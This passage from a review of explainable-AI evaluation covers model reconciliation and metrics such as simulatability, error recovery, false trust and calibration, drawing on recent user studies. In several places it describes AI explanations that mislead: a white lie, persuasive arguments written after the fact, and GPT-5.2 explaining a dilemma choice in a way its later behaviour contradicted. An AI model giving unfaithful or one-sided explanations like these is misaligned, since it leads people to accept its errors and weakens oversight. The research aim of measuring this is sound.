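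Suppose an unnecessary alert wastes one minute and skipping a necessary one delays the engines by 50 minutes. The commander should then send the alert unless the chance that RADAR is right is below about 2%. Even a commander who was 90% sure that RADAR was wrong should still send it.

Under this rule, an AI with many false beliefs about dangers would win nearly every dispute of this kind, and the unnecessary precautions would add up. The estimate of $p$ should therefore come from how often the AI has been right about similar facts, not from how confident it sounds.

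In RADAR's simpler approach, the commander always has the last word, which makes sense because the commander will answer for the result. But once the commander has decided, the two models match and the dispute is no longer visible. *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* instead labels each fact as confirmed by both sides, reported only by the machine, reported only by the person, or in conflict. With labels like these, whoever took over from the commander would see that the rule about the engines was still in dispute and could phone the station chief about it.

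## How explanation quality is measured

A program can score an explanation by counting its corrections and checking whether the plan now looks optimal. It takes more work to ask people what they think of the explanation, and even more to test whether they can predict the AI's behaviour, decide well with its help or notice when it is wrong. The extra work is worthwhile because many misleading explanations score well on the easier measures.

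### Completeness and length

Researchers in planning usually report whether an explanation is complete and how many corrections it contains. Both measures are easy to compute and reproduce. But they are calculated from the AI's estimate of what the listener believes, so they would be the same if the real listener misunderstood the explanation or never read it.

The Fetch robot's single correction about its arm would get full marks. So would the faulty sensor's report of a blocked corridor and, without the truth rule, the white lie about the door. A program could also count the remaining differences between the AI's model and the person's. This would reveal the Fetch's omissions and the lie, but not the sensor's error, because the AI's own model is the standard of comparison.

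Scoring an explanation by how few corrections it makes also penalises breadth, which can help people. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018) describes a study of a music recommender in which the breadth of an explanation affected people's understanding more than its accuracy did.

### Satisfaction and trust

Ratings come from questionnaires. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, lists many of them, including the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, which people answer on a five- or six-point scale. Researchers may also ask how clear an explanation was or how much people trust the AI. Designers need these ratings because people may ignore a system that irritates them, but a fluent explanation can earn high ratings even if it is false.

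Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked 125 people to judge a language model's answers to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The problems came from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Participants had finished high school, so they could follow an explanation but would seldom be able to solve the problem. Each saw eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment. One group saw only the answers. The other four also saw one of the following:

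- the reasoning trace, which is the text the model generates before its answer
- a summary of the trace
- an argument that the answer was right
- arguments for and against the answer

In 83% of cases, people said the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for the reasoning trace. But a different model wrote the argument afterwards, without any record of how the first model had reached the answer.

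When people called a trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers, though only half were right, and 55.8% of their judgments were correct. When they called it unhelpful, they accepted far fewer answers, and 66.7% of their judgments were correct. The pattern reversed for explanations that argued both sides, so a designer can't correct for the problem by discounting high ratings.

Confidence can also rise without any improvement in accuracy. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, asked 27 students to find the missing panel in visual patterns. The students answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation. They could change their answer after each step.

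| Stage | Right answers | Confidence, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer made the students more accurate, and the explanation only made them more confident. Both increases were statistically significant.

### Predicting what the AI will do

Simulatability tests compare how well someone predicts the AI without and with an explanation. In the two-stage test from *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, a predictor $P$ knows the question $x$, the AI's answer $y$ and a new question $x'$, and sees the explanation $e$ only in the second stage. Slightly simplified, the two predictions are

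$$\hat{y}'_1 = P(x, y, x') \qquad \hat{y}'_2 = P(x, y, e, x')$$

The gain is the difference in accuracy between the second prediction and the first. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* divides this by the largest gain that was possible:

$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 80%, the normalised gain is one third. A score of zero means the explanations made no difference, and a negative score means they misled the predictor.

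The researchers tested 18 language models this way, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, using 7,000 pairs of cases. In one task, the model judged from a short description whether a patient had heart disease, and the new patient differed from the first in at most two features. Five other models made the predictions. The normalised gain ranged from 11% to 37%, depending on which model gave the explanations. It also varied by subject, from 6% on moral dilemmas to 43% on diabetes.

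Depending on the model, between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to a wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men when swerving would have killed four women. It explained that it would not intervene because the numbers were equal. Anyone who believed this explanation would have expected it to stay on course when the researchers swapped the men and the women, but it swerved.

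An explanation can also improve predictions without describing what produced the decision. The researchers replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The normalised gain, averaged by model family, fell from 30–36% to 28–33%. They take the drop as evidence that models have some information about themselves that outsiders lack. This seems right, but about nine-tenths of the gain remained when the explanations came from models with no access to the original reasoning.

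Tests on mistakes that models make in ordinary use are harder to pass. *Would this change your answer?* describes a program that finds such mistakes and edits the prompt to discover what causes them. For example, the language model Gemma misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 attempts when the function's inputs were called "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were renamed "a" and "b". A good explanation of the mistake would let a reader predict that renaming the inputs makes it much less frequent.

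The researchers then tested three tools that read a network's activity, and none helped another model make such predictions. Descriptions from one of them, the natural language autoencoder, usually mentioned both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that made a difference.

People seem to gain less than models do from explanations when predicting a model's answers. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions, each a variation on an original question. If the original was whether a cheetah could outrun a car, the new one might be about a sports car. Explanations raised people's accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, which is about 15 more correct predictions in 700 and could easily be chance. Their confidence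 rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5.

Some explanations contained a plausible detail that was irrelevant to the new question. In one of Hong and Roth's examples, an explanation compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, and a participant inferred from this that the model would classify police officers' work as dangerous.

When language models made the predictions, the average gains were about 15 points for a strong predictor and 31 for a weak one. On the questions that people also answered, the model's prediction matched the person's only about 60% of the time, while a coin toss would match about half the time. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026), which tests whether models can replace people in studies of explanations, shows that on one task the models did so well without help that explanations had little room to improve their scores. Models that already know the answer are therefore a poor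 guide to what would help people who don't know it.

Simulatability also does not measure whether the AI is right. A person passes the test by correctly predicting that a robot will avoid a corridor, even if the corridor is clear and the person has come to believe it is blocked.

### When people follow the AI more and do worse

Decision accuracy is the share of questions that people get right with the AI's help. Suppose an AI answers 100 questions, each with two options, and is right on 80. Without explanations, people follow it on 80% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. With explanations, they follow it on 90% of its right answers and 95% of its wrong ones. They get 8 more questions right where the AI is right but 9 fewer where it is wrong, so decision accuracy falls from 74% to 73%.

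| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers followed, out of 80 | 64 | 72 |
| Wrong answers followed, out of 20 | 10 | 19 |
| Wrong answers corrected, out of 20 | 10 | 1 |
| Times people followed the AI | 74 | 91 |
| Questions people got right | 74 | 73 |

People rely on the AI much more when it gives explanations, and they do slightly worse. Researchers who measured only reliance would count this as a success, while those who measured only accuracy would find almost no change and miss that people had nearly stopped catching errors.

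Let $a$ be the AI's accuracy, $r$ the share of its right answers that people follow, and $e$ their error recovery, which is the share of its wrong answers on which they still choose the right one. Their accuracy is

$$a\,r + (1-a)\,e$$

With these explanations, $r$ rises from 0.8 to 0.9 and $e$ falls from 0.5 to 0.05. The gain outweighs the loss only if the AI is right more than about 82% of the time. If it were right 90% of the time, the explanations would raise people's decision accuracy from 77% to 81.5%, even though people would miss 95% of the AI's errors. A one-sided argument for every answer can therefore pass a test of decision accuracy if the AI is usually right.

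Someone who accepted all 100 answers would score 80%, better than either group. If accuracy were the only goal, the best explanation would persuade people to stop judging the answers for themselves.

Error recovery exposes the problem, but it needs to be paired with a second measure. In a two-option task, a person who rejected every answer from the AI would have an error recovery of 100% but get only 20 questions right. An explanation so poor that it led people to reject everything the AI said would therefore get a perfect score. Cohen and colleagues report error recovery alongside $r$, which they call agreement with correct predictions.

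Palod and colleagues combine acceptance of right and wrong answers into one figure, false trust, which is the share of the answers people accept that are wrong. If $w$ is the share of wrong answers that people accept, then

$$\text{false trust} = \frac{(1-a)\,w}{a\,r + (1-a)\,w}$$

In the example, false trust rises from 13.5% (10 of 74) to 20.9% (19 of 91). False trust can also fall while people accept more wrong answers, if their acceptance of right answers grows faster.

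### Three trials of language-model explanations

Cohen and colleagues ran two larger experiments with students, in groups of 20. Each student answered ten questions, which the researchers chose so that the AI was right on six and wrong on four. In one experiment, 80 students answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, with help from ChatGPT-5.

| What students saw | Right answers followed | Error recovery | Accuracy |
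|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The AI's explanations improved accuracy significantly more than any other kind of help. They were also the only kind that took students above the 60% they would have scored by accepting every answer. Still, students with these explanations corrected fewer than half of the AI's errors. The paper also reports significant differences in error recovery, but it gives the same test statistic for recovery and accuracy, so one may be a copying error.

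In the other experiment, 100 students worked on the visual puzzles. Those who worked alone got 24.6% right, and those who saw the AI's answer got between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant difference between kinds of help. Error recovery was 16.2% for students who saw the AI's written explanations and 37.5% for those who saw probabilities.

The differences in recovery across the groups were not statistically significant ($p = 0.055$), but with only 80 judgments of wrong answers per group, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. The answers also came from different models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the explanation group and a specialised puzzle-solving network in the probability group, so some mistakes may have been easier to spot.

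In Palod and colleagues' study, where half of the AI's answers were wrong, the results were as follows.

| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | False trust | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.8% |
| One-sided argument | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.3% |
| Summary of reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 56.2% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.4% |
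| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% |

By the researchers' formula, false trust was highest when people saw no explanation. The researchers acknowledge this in a footnote and attribute it to people's limited knowledge, but they also write that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments significantly increased false trust compared with no explanation. One-sided arguments made people accept more wrong answers, but increased their acceptance of right answers by more. Reasoning traces barely changed people's acceptance of wrong answers.

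Two-sided arguments (for and against) produced the best results overall, though they tied with the traces on correct judgments. According to the paper, they were the only kind of explanation that made people both accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones, but the summaries also did so, by smaller margins. Each group made only about 100 judgments of wrong answers. Even if the judgments were all independent, a gap as large as the 11 points between one-sided and two-sided arguments would arise by chance about 12% of the time.

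The largest of the three trials found no benefit. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people predicted either whether a student had passed a course or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a short description of the person and GPT-4o's prediction. Three-quarters also saw an explanation, which was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive. Participants made 20 decisions and learned after each one whether they had been right.

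No kind of explanation significantly affected accuracy or how well people's confidence matched it, although the researchers had predicted that more persuasive explanations would lower accuracy. People followed the AI significantly more often with neutral explanations than with none, but extreme persuasion seemed to weaken this effect and made people slower to decide.

In a further, unplanned analysis, Marusich and colleagues found that explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones. The pattern matches the two-option example but is much milder. About 30% of people did better than the AI when they saw only its prediction or a neutral explanation, compared with about 23% of those who saw a persuasive one, but the difference was not significant.

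### Confidence in the right answers

Instead of asking people to accept or reject an answer, researchers can ask how likely it is to be right. People are well calibrated if the answers they call 70% likely are right about 70% of the time. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measure this by sorting $N$ answers into groups by confidence. If group $m$ contains $n_m$ answers, the expected calibration error is

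$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\, \big|\text{average confidence}_m - \text{accuracy}_m\big|$$

They also measure discrimination, which is the chance that a person is more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. If $C_i$ is the confidence in right answer $i$ and $C_j$ the confidence in wrong answer $j$, this is

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{N_{\text{right}}\, N_{\text{wrong}}} \sum_{i}\sum_{j} I(C_i > C_j)$$

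where $I$ is 1 if the inequality is true and 0 if not. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

Neither calibration nor discrimination is enough on its own. If an AI that is right 80% of the time reports 80% confidence in every answer, and people believe it, they are perfectly calibrated but can't tell which answers are wrong. If people are instead 99% sure of every right answer and 98% sure of every wrong one, they discriminate perfectly but would still act on nearly all the mistakes.

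Steyvers and colleagues tested 301 people on answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o. When people saw a model's ordinary explanation, their discrimination, or how well they could tell correct answers from incorrect ones, was about 0.6. The models' internal probabilities for their answers scored between 0.75 and 0.78, so the explanations left out useful information about which answers were likely to be wrong.

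The researchers then varied how long the explanations were and how certain they sounded. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Discrimination was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a bare statement such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]", and the statistical test supported there being no real difference. An explanation may therefore score well on a trust questionnaire only because it is long.

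Steyvers and colleagues simulated matching an explanation's wording to the model's internal probability by keeping only the cases in which an uncertain model had produced an uncertain explanation or a confident model a confident one. Both calibration and discrimination improved. The models are now old, and nobody tested the matched wording on a new group. Matched wording also corrects only people's belief about how far to trust the answer, and doesn't help them understand the reasons for it.

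People can misjudge their own performance, not just the AI's. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) reviews two experiments by Fernandes and colleagues, with 246 and 452 people. In the first, help from a language model raised scores on LSAT-style questions by about 3 points, but people overestimated their scores by about 4.

### Why the results differ

Explanations helped a great deal on the law-school questions but not at all in Marusich and colleagues' study. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) offers a reason for the difference. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions only as far as it lets people verify the AI's answer, and that in most tasks no explanation makes this easy.

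| Task | What a reader could check | Accuracy, compared with seeing only the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Law-school logic | Each step, against the wording of the question | Much higher |
| Visual puzzles | The pattern, after turning words back into shapes | No significant difference |
| Entrance-exam science | The working, with knowledge that most people lacked | Somewhat higher |
| Income and course results | Very little, since the description doesn't settle the answer | No significant difference |

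A faulty argument about a logic question can help a careful reader find the error because the flawed step is visible. This may be why the AI's explanations improved error recovery even though they defended wrong answers. But an explanation can give excellent reasons to expect a student to pass even when the student failed.

Palod and colleagues' results only partly fit this idea. People who said they already knew the answer did best with no explanation, judging 80% of answers correctly. Those who thought they could solve the problem with more time judged 64% correctly with arguments for and against, compared with 47.4% with no explanation. They could presumably check some of the arguments. But people who said they couldn't solve the problem also did better with reasoning traces than without, at 58.9% against 46.7%, and it's unclear what they could have checked. Perhaps they could tell when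 a trace was confused even if they couldn't follow the physics.

The tasks also differed in the models, the quality of the explanations and the people who took part. Cohen and colleagues warn that their two experiments can't separate these causes. A direct test would show everyone the same explanations but give only half the participants the material needed to check each step. If Fok and Weld are right, only the participants with that material should improve.

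*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) proposes scoring explanations by how well they help people tell right answers from wrong ones. It finds that improving this score requires outside information suited to the subject. For a rescue robot, that could be the camera image of the corridor.

### A test for explanations that correct beliefs

These trials recorded what people decided, but did not compare what they believed about the AI before and after the explanation. A correction could succeed on every measure so far and still leave a listener with new mistakes. A test suited to model reconciliation could go as follows:

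1. Ask participants how likely they think it is that each of several statements about the AI and its surroundings is true. Include beliefs that the explanation will correct, beliefs that it won't mention, and some that people probably already have right.
2. Give a randomly chosen half of them the explanation.
3. Ask everyone the same questions again.
4. Take the explanation away and ask them to predict what the AI will do in new tasks.
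5. Show them several of the AI's decisions, some of them wrong, and ask which they would accept.

A list of statements can give people ideas they didn't already have, just as the robot told its commander about a collapsed path by asking about it. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) notes that researchers usually find out how people understand a system through structured interviews, or by asking what they are thinking while they do another task. Researchers could ask open questions like these before showing the list. The group without an explanation would show how much people's beliefs changed just from being asked about them.

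Let $p_s$ be the probability that a person gives to statement $s$, and let $t_s$ be 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Over $n$ statements, the person's average error is

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{s} (p_s - t_s)^2$$

Suppose the Fetch robot tells an observer only that moving requires a tucked arm. All four of the statements below are true.

| Statement | Belief before | Belief after | Error before | Error after |
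|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving requires a tucked arm | 20% | 95% | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| Moving requires the robot to crouch | 50% | 10% | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| Tucking the arm makes the robot crouch | 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| The robot can pick things up with its arm out | 90% | 60% | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| Average | | | 0.29 | 0.31 |

The explanation almost perfectly corrects the belief it mentions, but the observer's beliefs become slightly less accurate overall. The observer treats the robot's silence about crouching as evidence and applies the rule about the arm too widely. A questionnaire that covered only the first statement would have made the explanation look completely successful.

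Vasileiou and Yeoh measure belief change by counting the conclusions that people gain or lose. This count would show when a single correction has changed many other beliefs. It doesn't show whether the changes were improvements, so researchers would still need to compare people's beliefs with the truth.

Researchers should also ask people separately about the AI's model and about the world. If a faulty sensor makes the robot report rubble in the corridor, researchers can ask whether the robot's model contains rubble there and whether rubble is really there. An honest explanation should make people sure of what the model contains, but it succeeds on the question about the corridor only if they remain willing to check.

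Predictions need a separate test because knowing more about how an AI works doesn't always help people predict what it will do. In *Inclusive Design of AI's Explanations* (2024), people watched an AI play a game, and some saw a display of its five best moves. The display improved their scores on how the AI worked but made their predictions of its next move worse, seemingly in part because the previous turn's moves were still on the screen when they had to predict the next one. For the Fetch, the new tasks should include unusual starting positions, such as arm tucked and torso raised.

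People should make some of the predictions days or weeks later. Koch describes a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which 994 students practised mathematics, some with a chatbot. A basic chatbot raised practice scores by 48%, but its users later scored 17% lower than the control group when they worked without it.

The wrong decisions in the last step should include some that participants could catch by understanding the AI accurately and others that they could catch only by checking the facts. If participants improve only on the first kind, they have learned about the AI from the explanation but haven't become more careful. Researchers should report agreement with right decisions alongside error recovery, so that general distrust isn't mistaken for good judgment.

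Such a test would need far more people than most of these studies had. An 80% chance of detecting a rise in error recovery from 50% to 60% would require about 385 judgments of wrong decisions per group, and more if the same person's judgments tend to be similar. Cohen and colleagues had 80 per group, and Palod and colleagues had about 100.
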